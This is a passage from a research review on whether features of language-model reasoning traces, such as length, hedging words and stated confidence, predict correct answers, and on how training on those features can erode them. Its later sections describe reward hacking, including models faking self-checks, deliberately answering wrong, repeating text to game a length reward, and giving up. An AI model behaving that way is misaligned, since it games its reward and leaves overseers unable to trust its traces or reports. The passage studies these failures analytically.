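| Agreement among answers | eight runs | Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.74 |
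| Probability of the whole response | token probabilities | OpenThinker2-32B | average of ten sets | 0.74 |
| Count of 50 high-entropy tokens | the trace and a word list | OpenThinker2-32B | average of ten sets | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | a changed prompt | OpenThinker2-32B | average of ten sets | 0.73 |
| Trace length | the trace or its token count | OpenThinker2-32B | average of ten sets | 0.73 |
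| Count of the best single token | the trace | OpenThinker2-32B | average of ten sets | 0.72 |
| Shape of token uncertainty | token probabilities | best result from five models | GSM8K and ProntoQA | 0.81 |
| Probe | the model's activations | a distilled R1 / QwQ-32B | school-level arithmetic | 0.85 / 0.56 |

The single-token row slightly overstates how well that signal predicts correctness, because the researchers picked the best word for each test set after seeing the results. The best word was "maybe" on seven of the ten sets.

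Figures from different test sets are hard to compare, partly because multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses. No signal from the model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out the highest AUROC this allows. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share of questions it knows is K, and the ceiling follows:

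K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

ceiling = K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

Qwen3-8B got 62.9% of GPQA-Diamond right. The chance of guessing correctly (c) is 25%, so the model knew the answer to about 51% of the questions (K). About 80% of its right answers therefore came from knowledge and 20% from lucky guesses. A signal that perfectly identified known answers would rank them all above a wrong answer, but would rank a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time, for an AUROC of 0.90. Agreement reached only 0.74, so guessing explains only part of its lower score on GPQA-Diamond.

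### Whether length depends on reasoning training

Devic and colleagues found that trace length predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.60 in the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.69 to 0.74 in the four reasoning models of that size. Length worked almost equally well when the prompt asked for an answer without mentioning confidence. They conclude that training for reasoning changes the relationship between length and accuracy.

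A flaw in the training algorithm could have produced this change. Liu and colleagues had shown that the algorithm penalizes long wrong outputs less per token. To test whether this was the cause, Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with the original algorithm and with a corrected one. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with the original and to 0.591 with the corrected version, so the flaw isn't necessary for the effect. But both increases are small, and the two trivia sets with free-form answers account for more than two thirds of the increase under the corrected version.

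Althoubi found no such dependence on training. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 in all eight models, averaging 0.872 in the reasoning models and 0.878 in the others. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Two of the comparisons use the same weights, because Qwen3 can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. The mode made little difference, with AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.838 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.865 and 0.854 for the larger one. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the signal.

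Althoubi attributes the conflict to answer format. On a multiple-choice or factual question, an ordinary model writes a short answer whether the question is easy or hard, so length varies little with difficulty. On a competition problem, even an ordinary model has to write out its working, and harder problems need more of it. Reasoning training makes a model write out its working for factual questions too, which would explain the improvement Devic and colleagues saw.

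That account is plausible, but the type of task probably matters more than the format of the answer. On TriviaQA, which takes free answers, length had an AUROC of 0.61 in the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model and 0.73 to 0.84 in the reasoning models. Training may also matter somewhat in Althoubi's own data. Subtracting the published drops from the MATH-500 figures gives a combined AUROC on the other four test sets of 0.74 to 0.78 for the four reasoning models and 0.71 to 0.73 for the four ordinary ones.

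Those falls of 0.08 to 0.22 for length are larger than the falls for most of the other signals, and Althoubi describes length as the least portable signal in the study. But a raw token count isn't fitted to any data, so it wasn't tuned to MATH-500. Length separates right from wrong answers less well on the other test sets, and multiple choice seems to be the main reason. Across models, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on mathematics with free answers and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple choice.

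### Length as a measure of difficulty

Trace length can have a high AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question 100 times, always in about 1,000 tokens, and is right 95 times. It answers a hard question 100 times, always in about 8,000 tokens, and is right 30 times. Even if length is unrelated to correctness within each question, ranking all 200 traces from shortest to longest gives an AUROC of 0.85, because most right answers come from the easy question and most wrong ones from the hard question.

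Something similar must happen on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B generated 4,000 traces there and got about 171 wrong. At least 85 of those wrong answers came from 17 of the 500 problems. A signal that only identified those problems as hard would already have a good AUROC.

Length predicts correctness to some extent even among problems of similar difficulty. Devic and colleagues tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems that a language model had sorted by difficulty, and length predicted correctness better than chance within every level. Those levels are broad, so a stricter test compares answers to the same problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared ten answers per problem from two distilled R1 models on 150 problems, leaving out problems where the answers were all right or all wrong. Wrong answers averaged 5,541 tokens longer than right ones in the smaller model and 5,910 longer in the larger.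 Feng and colleagues had also found that shorter traces for the same question were more often right in most of their ten models.

Some of this remaining signal may come from unfinished traces, which are long and wrong. A user can usually spot these without measuring anything, because the answer is missing. On AIME, 9.2% of Qwen3-8B's traces hit Althoubi's limit of 32,768 tokens, and 27.8% of its answers were wrong, so unfinished traces could account for a third of the errors. Devic and colleagues set a limit of only 4,096 tokens.

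Length also stops predicting correctness when nearly every question is too hard. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two question sets. On Omni-MATH, where both models were right about 70% of the time, accuracy fell by 6.2% for R1 and 3% for Claude with each additional 1,000 words of reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields, both models were right about 9% of the time and accuracy had no visible relationship with length.

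### Where to set a threshold

A user who acts on trace length has to decide how long is too long, and the right cutoff differs between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) sorted each model's traces on 150 MATH-500 problems by length into ten groups of 45.

| Group | DeepSeek-R1, average words | DeepSeek-R1, accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, average words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy |
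|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 93.3% | 1,013 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 5 | 403 | 84.4% | 2,043 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 534 | 84.4% | 2,412 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
| 8 | 1,359 | 80.0% | 3,887 | 75.6% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

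R1's accuracy falls sharply in its longest traces. Qwen3's accuracy falls from 100% in the second group to 68.9% in the ninth, then recovers in the last. With 45 traces per group, a figure near 80% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the recovery could be partly due to chance. The table only partly supports Zhai and colleagues, who describe Qwen3's accuracy as essentially flat and suggest that R1 writes long traces when it has trouble with a problem, whereas Qwen3 writes them by default.

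A token limit may also have contributed to R1's collapse. The paper reports a limit of 8,192 tokens, and mathematical text usually takes well over one token per word, so many of the longest R1 traces were probably close to the limit. R1 was right only about 80% of the time overall, although Wang and colleagues had measured 92.5% on the hardest MATH-500 problems alone. The limit apparently didn't apply to Qwen3, whose longest traces averaged more than 8,192 words.

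A single length threshold can't work for both models. Treating traces over 2,000 words as likely wrong would flag roughly the longest fifth of R1's traces, whose answers were correct 53% of the time, and at least half of Qwen3's, whose answers were correct about 75% of the time.

A threshold can fail on a new task for the same reason. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. A limit of 10,000 tokens might pick out traces that are going wrong on MATH-500, but the average AIME trace would exceed it, even though 72% of the model's AIME answers were right.

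More elaborate scores have the same problem. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on one model family and applied it to another. It usually ranked answers well, with an AUROC of at least 0.81 in five of six transfers, but the probabilities it assigned were less reliable. When the combination was fitted on Gemma-3, its probabilities differed from Olmo-3's actual accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 10 when it was fitted on Olmo-3 itself. A user could rely on the transferred score to decide which answers to check first, but not to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

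### Words of doubt inside a trace

Hedging is more direct evidence of doubt than length is, at least in people. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained a word such as "might", "perhaps" or "probably". On Omni-MATH, traces with more hedging were right less often, but the correlation was weak, at −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 for R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the second figure could be due to chance. Their list of hedging words contains "should", "would" and "rather", which often express no doubt, and leaves out "maybe", the most useful single word in the tests by Devic and colleagues.

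Individual words predicted correctness better. The researchers compared accuracy in traces containing a given word with the model's overall accuracy on the test set. The words linked to the lowest accuracy included "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard". When R1 wrote "guess" on Omni-MATH, its accuracy was about 30%, or 42% of its usual level. Claude's accuracy dropped much less in traces with the same word, to about 55%.

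One simple rule predicts a wrong answer if the trace contains any of five words. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam. A threshold on the model's stated confidence scored 0.065 and 0.085 on the same benchmarks.

The rule may do less well on new questions, because the researchers appear to have chosen the words using all the data, including the test questions. Some of the words may also indicate a problem's subject rather than the model's doubt. The five words come from a list of 25 that includes "positions", "constraints", "combination" and "four", which are common in counting and arrangement problems. R1 correctly answered 58% of Omni-MATH's discrete mathematics problems, which include counting and arrangement problems, and 78% of its algebra problems.

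*SELFDOUBT*, whose monitor compares hedging with verifying words, later found that traces with no hedging were right 96% of the time across seven models and three benchmarks. Such traces are probably also short and mostly answer easy questions, so the figure doesn't show that the lack of hedging matters in itself.

### What wording adds to length

Longer traces tend to contain more words of every kind, so counts of "wait" or "maybe" may simply measure length. Devic and colleagues found a median rank correlation above 0.8 between trace length and the number of high-entropy tokens in two reasoning models. For OpenThinker2, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.728, the high-entropy token count 0.738, and the two together 0.739. Adding the count to length therefore raised AUROC by about 0.01.

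Althoubi reports that counts of hedging expressions, including "wait", predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Without the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts predict correctness only because they track length.

But the correction may distort the result. The same procedure took Gemma-3-12B's hedging score from 0.467 to 0.148. This probably happened because many of Gemma's outputs contain few or no hedging words, not because hedging is an excellent sign of a right answer among outputs of similar length. If a long output and a short one both contain no hedging words, the long one gets a lower corrected score because it was expected to hedge more. The corrected score then ranks outputs largely by length, in the wrong direction. Length has an AUROC of 0.893 for this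 model, and reversing it gives 0.107, close to the 0.148 that Althoubi found.

A simpler adjustment divides the number of hedges by the length of the trace. This gave 0.611 for Qwen3-8B, so hedging may still carry a little information. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* found denser hedging in wrong traces on only one task, a set of abstract grid puzzles, where wrong traces had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters with trace length held fixed.

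Revision predicts correctness no better than hedging does. Neither the density of self-corrections nor bursts of backtracking added much predictive value beyond trace length, so simple counts of revision are unlikely to help much if the length is already known. The failed-step fraction, however, was better than length for selecting traces.

### Doubt in the final answer

Hedging in a trace differs from hedging in the final answer, where the model addresses the user and may have been asked how sure it is. Devic and colleagues asked models for their confidence in several ways. For the four larger reasoning models, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71 when they chose a phrase such as "highly likely", and 0.72 to 0.76 when they gave a number from 0 to 100. Skywork-OR1, one of the four, gave only multiples of five and favored 85 and 95, so many of its answers had identical scores.

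Combining stated confidence with trace length predicts correctness better than using either alone, because the errors they miss are partly different. The researchers put both on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then added them, counting shorter traces as positive. An answer with confidence one standard deviation above average and a trace half a standard deviation shorter than average would score 1.5. This sum beat either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, test set and prompt. When confidence was stated as a number, the sum's average AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77, about one to three points above the better single signal.

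A trace can also sound less confident than its final answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, R1's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 78 percentage points, and it was right only 8.6% of the time, so it must have claimed high confidence in most of its wrong answers. Yet the median share of trace sentences with a hedge was about 20% for R1 and Claude on this set, compared with 10% on Omni-MATH. Some of that increase may come from the traces containing more prose and less algebra.

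### Agreement, token probabilities and probes

Agreement between answers was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's study, but measuring it requires generating several answers to each problem. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of about 7,000 tokens per problem, so eight answers take more than 56,000. A program must also be able to compare the answers, which is easy with numbers but hard with essays.

Agreement is a misleading signal when a model repeats the same mistake, and reasoning makes this more common. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem matched. For Qwen3-8B, they matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. On GPQA-Diamond, the rates were 77% and 65%, while random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. For both sizes of Qwen3, agreement predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on.

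To test whether trace features could help a user choose among the eight answers, Althoubi used signals such as length, hedging and a probe to give some answers more weight in a vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test set did significantly better than plain majority voting. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. This experiment didn't test picking a single trace, which is how Feng and colleagues used the failed-step fraction.

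Token probabilities take little compute to obtain but can be unreliable predictors of correctness. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the entropy of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.803 on AIME but 0.389 on MATH-500, which is worse than chance. One reason may be that a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its trace, so it writes right and wrong answers with similar certainty. Measuring uncertainty throughout the trace avoids this problem. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* does this with features such as the slope of the uncertainty, and reports its best AUROC, 0.81, on arithmetic and simple logic problems.

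Probes read the model's activations, so they don't depend on its choice of words. They usually need examples with known answers, and they can fail on another model, as the figures of 0.85 and 0.56 suggest. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure that needs no such examples. The measure compares a model's activations at the end of its trace with directions associated with words for doubt and certainty, then combines the result with the average entropy of the trace. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, it outperformed established methods, even after controlling for length. Pushing activations along the doubt directions could also make a model hesitate on simple questions. The measure requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services don't have.

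### Beyond mathematics and multiple choice

Trace length predicts correctness on some factual questions. Using the prompt that asks for numerical confidence, Devic and colleagues found that length had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81 on medical exam questions and 0.73 to 0.84 on trivia for the four larger reasoning models. The AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.60 on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level fields. They were 0.56 to 0.69 when models had to guess from census details whether a person's income was above a threshold, a task on which even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong.

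The relationship can also reverse. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asked models to identify causes and effects in real documents, and scored them on how many true relationships they found and how many false ones they added. Most models scored slightly higher when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. The correlation was statistically significant in only two models, and below 0.2 in both. Longer reasoning may help here because a document can contain many relationships, and a model that stops early will miss some.

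None of these studies included tasks such as giving open-ended legal advice or writing a large piece of software. Answers to such tasks can be partly right, and a long trace may only mean that the task was large.

### When a provider shows only a summary

Most of the trace signals require the full trace. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because both models' complete traces were available. *SELFDOUBT* notes that proprietary services also withhold the token probabilities for the reasoning.

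Researchers don't seem to have tested how well these signals predict correctness when taken from a summary of the trace, but some losses are predictable. A summary replaces the model's words, so a count of "wait" or "maybe" would measure the summary's style. The summary might mention a major change of method, but would probably omit most small checks and abandoned attempts, which the failed-step fraction and measures of bursts depend on. Its length would also be a poor guide to the length of the trace.

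When the trace is hidden, its length is still available if the provider reports how many tokens the model used. A user can also ask for a confidence score or run the question several times without seeing a trace. The visible answer may contain some evidence of correctness as well, since hedging was associated with lower accuracy and self-correction with higher accuracy in the user-visible responses that Nyandwi and colleagues examined.

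## Why training on a correctness signal could destroy it

If traces with a certain feature more often lead to right answers, a developer may want to train a model to produce that feature. Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." suggests that this can backfire. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization that breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Here the goal is a right answer, and the proxy is a trace feature such as length or self-correction.

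### How a signal fades

Suppose a model writes 100 traces and 60 are right. A resolved self-check, which reaches a verdict on the step it examines, appears in 70% of the right traces and 35% of the wrong ones. A trace with such a check therefore has a 75% chance of being right, compared with 60% for all traces. If the developer then rewards self-checks, and they spread to nearly every trace while accuracy stays the same, a trace with a check will be right only about 60% of the time.

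| | Right traces with a check | Wrong traces with a check | Accuracy with a check | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 75% | 41% |
| After training | 57 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 61% | 43% |
| If every trace has one | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | no such traces |

After training, a check barely changes the odds that an answer is correct, because checks are almost as common in wrong traces as in right ones. The lift is still 18 points, but only seven traces lack a check. AUROC, which reflects how few traces lack one, falls from 0.675 to 0.525.

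Accuracy may also change during training. If the new rates stay at 95% and 90% and learning to check raises accuracy to 80%, a trace with a check is right 81% of the time. Readers are then better off, even though a check is almost no evidence that an answer is right. If accuracy instead falls to 40% because the model learns to display checks but gets worse at solving problems, a trace with a check is right only 41% of the time. A reader who still trusted the old figure of 75% would be 34 percentage points too confident.

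A feature such as self-checking can even become a weaker predictor of correct answers because it helps the model reach them. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), small models that learned to verify their steps also became better at planning them, even with reflection switched off. If a model like this keeps working until a check passes, nearly all its traces will contain a passed check, and the remaining errors will be those its checks miss.

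The number of self-checks could rise under any of these outcomes. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that reflective expressions and MATH-500 accuracy rose together when the reward for each step was linked to the final outcome. This doesn't show whether reflection still predicted which traces were correct.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the original model's behaviour and ending up with a lower true reward than before. This covers the worst outcome, but not one in which the signal weakens while accuracy holds steady, even though readers would then have lost a way to spot errors.

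Accuracy can look safe early in training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes cases in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms, which affect trace features differently.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. The trace with the lowest failed-step fraction probably has cleaner reasoning than most, but the judge may also have drawn its graph favourably by chance. If real quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a trace that scores 10 points better than average will typically be only 5 points better in quality. The best-scoring trace is still the best choice, but its score overstates its quality.

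Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. In most models, shorter traces are more often right, but a ten-word trace is too short for the working a hard problem needs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. The effect is weak when errors are normally distributed, but if very large errors are common enough, the highest-scoring traces can get worse as their scores rise.

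In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, easy questions produce both short traces and right answers. Training a model to write shorter traces doesn't make its questions easier, so every trace could get shorter without accuracy improving. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

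Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In the traditional example, British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a model rewarded for self-checks could write "let me check" and then approve whatever it had written. This requires no intention to deceive, because training reinforces any wording that earns reward. Deliberate manipulation of the measure would be a further problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this but expected that later systems might be capable of it.

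### Removing the signs of trouble

Penalizing a sign of error can be worse than rewarding a sign of correctness, because it removes a warning. In the earlier example of 100 traces, someone who checked only the 40 answers whose traces contained revisions would have found 20 of the 26 errors.

Now suppose that training penalizes revision until none of the 100 traces shows any. If the model still makes its repairs but no longer writes them in a recognizable form, 74 answers are still right, but the traces no longer show which 40 answers are risky. If it stops making repairs, only 62 answers are right.

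He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed something similar when they rewarded a small Qwen3 model for certainty instead of correctness. They trained it on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was correct, so the model also became more confident in its wrong answers. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

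Training can also change the wording of a trace. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding certainty may eventually produce overconfidence, worse reasoning and traces that leave out transition words. If the missing words include "wait" and "alternatively", a reader would see fewer signs of errors even as the reasoning got worse.

### Cheap and costly features

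A feature should lose its value as a correctness signal faster if it is almost as easy to produce in a wrong trace as in a right one. Writing "wait" takes one token in either, so training can easily add it to both.

A check against the conditions of a problem is harder to fake. In the earlier puzzle about two numbers with a sum of 17 and a product of 60, the wrong answer of 6 and 11 has the right sum but a product of 66. The model could show a passed check for that answer only by writing false arithmetic or leaving out a condition, and a program could detect either. If the reward counts only complete checks that the program confirms, the model has to solve the puzzle to earn it.

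Most recalculations are less closely tied to the answer. In the pencil problem, confirming that 23 × 7 = 161 doesn't show that the problem called for multiplication. A trace can contain any number of correct recalculations and still reach a wrong answer. Rewarding recalculations might teach a model to fill its traces with accurate but pointless arithmetic. The model would take longer to learn this than to learn to write "wait", but readers would be little better able to judge whether its answer is right.

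How hard a feature is to fake also depends on what checks it. He and colleagues point out that a compiler or a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. A language model acting as judge may well become less reliable, because a stronger model can write more convincing false checks.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) tries to reward only useful reflection. The reflection must judge the previous step accurately and propose a valid correction or a specific next step. Complaints such as "This is wrong" incur a penalty if they offer nothing more. A model can't satisfy this rule just by writing "wait", but the rule still fails if the judge accepts a plausible but false correction.

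### Choosing among finished traces

Using a feature only to choose among finished traces doesn't change the model, so in the example above, self-checks would still appear in 70% of correct traces and 35% of incorrect ones. If those rates hold within a single question, choosing a trace with a self-check gives a 75% chance of a correct answer, no matter how many times this selection is repeated.

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, but causal effects require an intervention. Choosing the shortest trace therefore can't break the link between length and accuracy in the model, but it can still select a bad trace. This may have happened with Qwen, whose shortest traces had an accuracy of zero.

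Gao and colleagues measured this kind of damage from selection. They generated n answers to a prompt, used a small reward model to pick the best, and scored that pick with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. As n grew, the larger model's score rose and then fell, following

score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Going from 16 candidates to 64 raises d only from 1.35 to 1.78, so selection moves the answers slowly. Reinforcement learning can keep changing the model, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it moved much further from the original model. When they compared the two methods at the same small-model score, however, the damage looked similar, so selection is safer partly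 because it usually stops earlier.

Agreement among answers was the strongest single predictor in Althoubi's tests, and a majority vote uses it without changing the model. A study by He and colleagues instead used it as a training reward, rewarding a model for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, but later agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Careful tuning only delayed the collapse, to about 1,000 steps in the most stable setup, although training on small sets of problems avoided it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found this reward unreliable, with stable results only for a model specialized in mathematics and tested on mathematics.

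Each round of training raises the odds of whichever answer is already the most common. If the odds double each time, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, 73% and then 84%, whether or not it is right. Once all the attempts agree on every question, agreement can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

If a developer trains the next model on the selected traces, the feature used to select them can also spread, just as it would under a direct reward.

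### When a reward can preserve the link

The main argument against this pessimism is that developers can reward right answers as well as the feature. This should stop a model from gaining by producing the feature at the expense of accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily keep the feature useful as a signal of correctness. If a self-check earns a bonus in every trace, training doesn't discourage the model from including one when its answer is wrong. The same is true if the bonus applies only when the answer is right, because a self-check that accompanies a wrong answer still isn't penalized.

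The link is more likely to survive if the feature earns reward in right traces and loses it in wrong ones. Suppose a check adds 1 point when the answer is right and subtracts 3 when it is wrong. Including a check then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average when the model has an 80% chance of being right, but loses 0.6 points when the chance is 60%. The model does best by including a check only when its chance of being right is above 75%, so the check remains informative if the model can estimate that chance. But the check would then indicate confidence, whether or not any checking took place. The penalty would also discourage checks on hard questions, where they may be most useful.

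It is simpler to apply this idea to confidence itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, after answering. They used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, it does best on average by stating q = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns an average of 0.36, while claiming certainty earns only 0.2.

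If the correctness reward has too little weight relative to the confidence term, a model can score higher by answering wrong on purpose. Without the correctness reward, an answer given with honest confidence at p = 0.6 averages −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. If the confidence term counts double, the honest answer averages p(2p − 1), so deliberate failure scores higher whenever p is below one half.

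Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give general conditions for avoiding this. Higher confidence must increase the reward for right answers and reduce it for wrong ones, honest confidence must give the highest average reward, and a better chance of being right must always bring more reward. In a small Qwen model, rewarding only the match between confidence and correctness drove accuracy almost to zero. With the double-weighted term, accuracy barely changed on one mathematics set but fell to nearly zero on another. On a set of questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest questions, compared with 21.0% when training for correctness alone, and 53.0% on the easiest, compared with 62.7%.

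Training on a signal with the balanced reward can improve it. On a similar set of questions, Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only right answers raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, while the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50. With their combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the AUROC was 0.69. Goodhart's law didn't apply because the reward depended on how well confidence matched correctness, not on how high it was. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence stated within the reasoning, which is closer to a trace feature.

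This protection has limits. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from reward hacking. The combined reward can also fail if a model has to get worse at one question to get better at another. A model with a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly earns 0.5 in total, while one with chances of 90% and 5% earns about 0.81, even though its average accuracy is lower.

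The reward also requires known answers during training, so it can't directly maintain the link on questions nobody can grade. After training on the questions above, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points on that set and 21 points across six others. The AUROC held up much better, at 0.68 on the other sets, so the model's confidence still helped rank its answers even where the stated percentages were unreliable.

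## What happened when models were trained on length, reflection and self-correction

Testing whether a trace feature still predicts correct answers after models are trained on it requires measuring its predictive power before and after training. Almost no one has done this. Most of the experiments aimed to make models more efficient or more accurate, so they report accuracy and trace length, and readers have to infer how training affected the feature's predictive power.

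### A length reward met partly by repetition

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, began with a Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to write long traces by imitating another reasoning model. When they rewarded only right answers, the traces grew until many of them overran the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell. They then added length to the reward under three rules:

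- a right answer always earns more than a wrong one;
- a short right answer earns more than a long one;
- a long wrong answer loses less than a short one.

The last rule should encourage the model to keep working when it is unlikely to be right. But it also lets a model that can't solve a problem avoid most of the penalty by filling the space with any text. For example, a wrong answer might lose 10 points if it is very short and almost none if it nearly fills the limit. At first the new reward steadied both length and accuracy. With enough training, though, the model lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

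To fix this, they penalized repeated phrases at the tokens where the repetition occurred. This made traces shorter and improved results on the test sets. With both the length reward and the repetition penalty, training raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.1% to 59.4% and on MMLU-Pro from 32.0% to 34.6%.

Yeo and colleagues did not test whether length still predicted correctness after training. Their reward pushes right answers to be short and wrong ones to be long, so it may have strengthened the link. If so, wrong answers would be easier to spot, but only because the reward had made them longer.

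Another of their experiments varied how far back from the end of a trace the credit for a right answer reached. When only the last stretch of text earned much credit, the model wrote "alternatively" and switched approaches more often, quickly gave up on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer, and became less accurate. The word became rarer under one poor reward and more common under another, so its frequency is a bad guide to whether training is going well.

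### Rewarding length and rewarding brevity

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested simpler rewards on three sizes of Qwen3. In one set of runs they rewarded length and in another they penalized it:

long reward = c + L/6,144

short reward = c − L/6,144

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the trace length in tokens, and 6,144 is the training limit. The table shows what happened as training went on.

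| Model | Short reward | Long reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | length fell, then collapsed after about step 35; accuracy dropped even among outputs with an answer | length rose almost to the limit; only about 35% of outputs contained an answer |
| Qwen3-4B | length fell, then rose again because wrong outputs grew longer; fewer outputs contained an answer | length rose; fewer outputs contained an answer |
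| Qwen3-8B | length fell and mostly stayed low; accuracy held up | length rose; only about 40% of outputs contained an answer |

The reward formulas partly explain these results. Under the long reward, a model that stops at 2,500 tokens with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91 on average. If it reaches the limit without answering, it scores 1. It would score even higher by writing almost to the limit and then answering, but it could easily run over. Under the short reward, an answer that takes 4,000 tokens and has a 50% chance of being right scores −0.15 on average, while an instant wrong answer scores about 0. The smallest model may therefore have scored higher by giving up than by working through the problem.

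Qwen3-4B's longer wrong answers are harder to explain, because they reduced the model's reward. He, Zhou and colleagues suspect that constant pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. The training algorithm may also have contributed. Its published version divides each output's contribution by the output's length, which Liu and colleagues had found weakens the penalty on long wrong outputs.

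In that run, right answers kept getting shorter while wrong ones got longer, so the gap in length between them must have widened even as the model got worse at finishing its answers. Much of the extra gap would be useless to a reader, who can already see when an answer is missing.

To check whether the extra length under the long reward was repetition, the researchers counted sentences containing certain keywords at an early and a later stage of training. The share of these sentences rose, and it rose most where traces had grown most. But the researchers had picked the keywords by reading outputs from the unstable stages of training, so some increase was almost certain. Their examples of near-identical paragraphs are better evidence of repetition.

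### A length reward that changes direction

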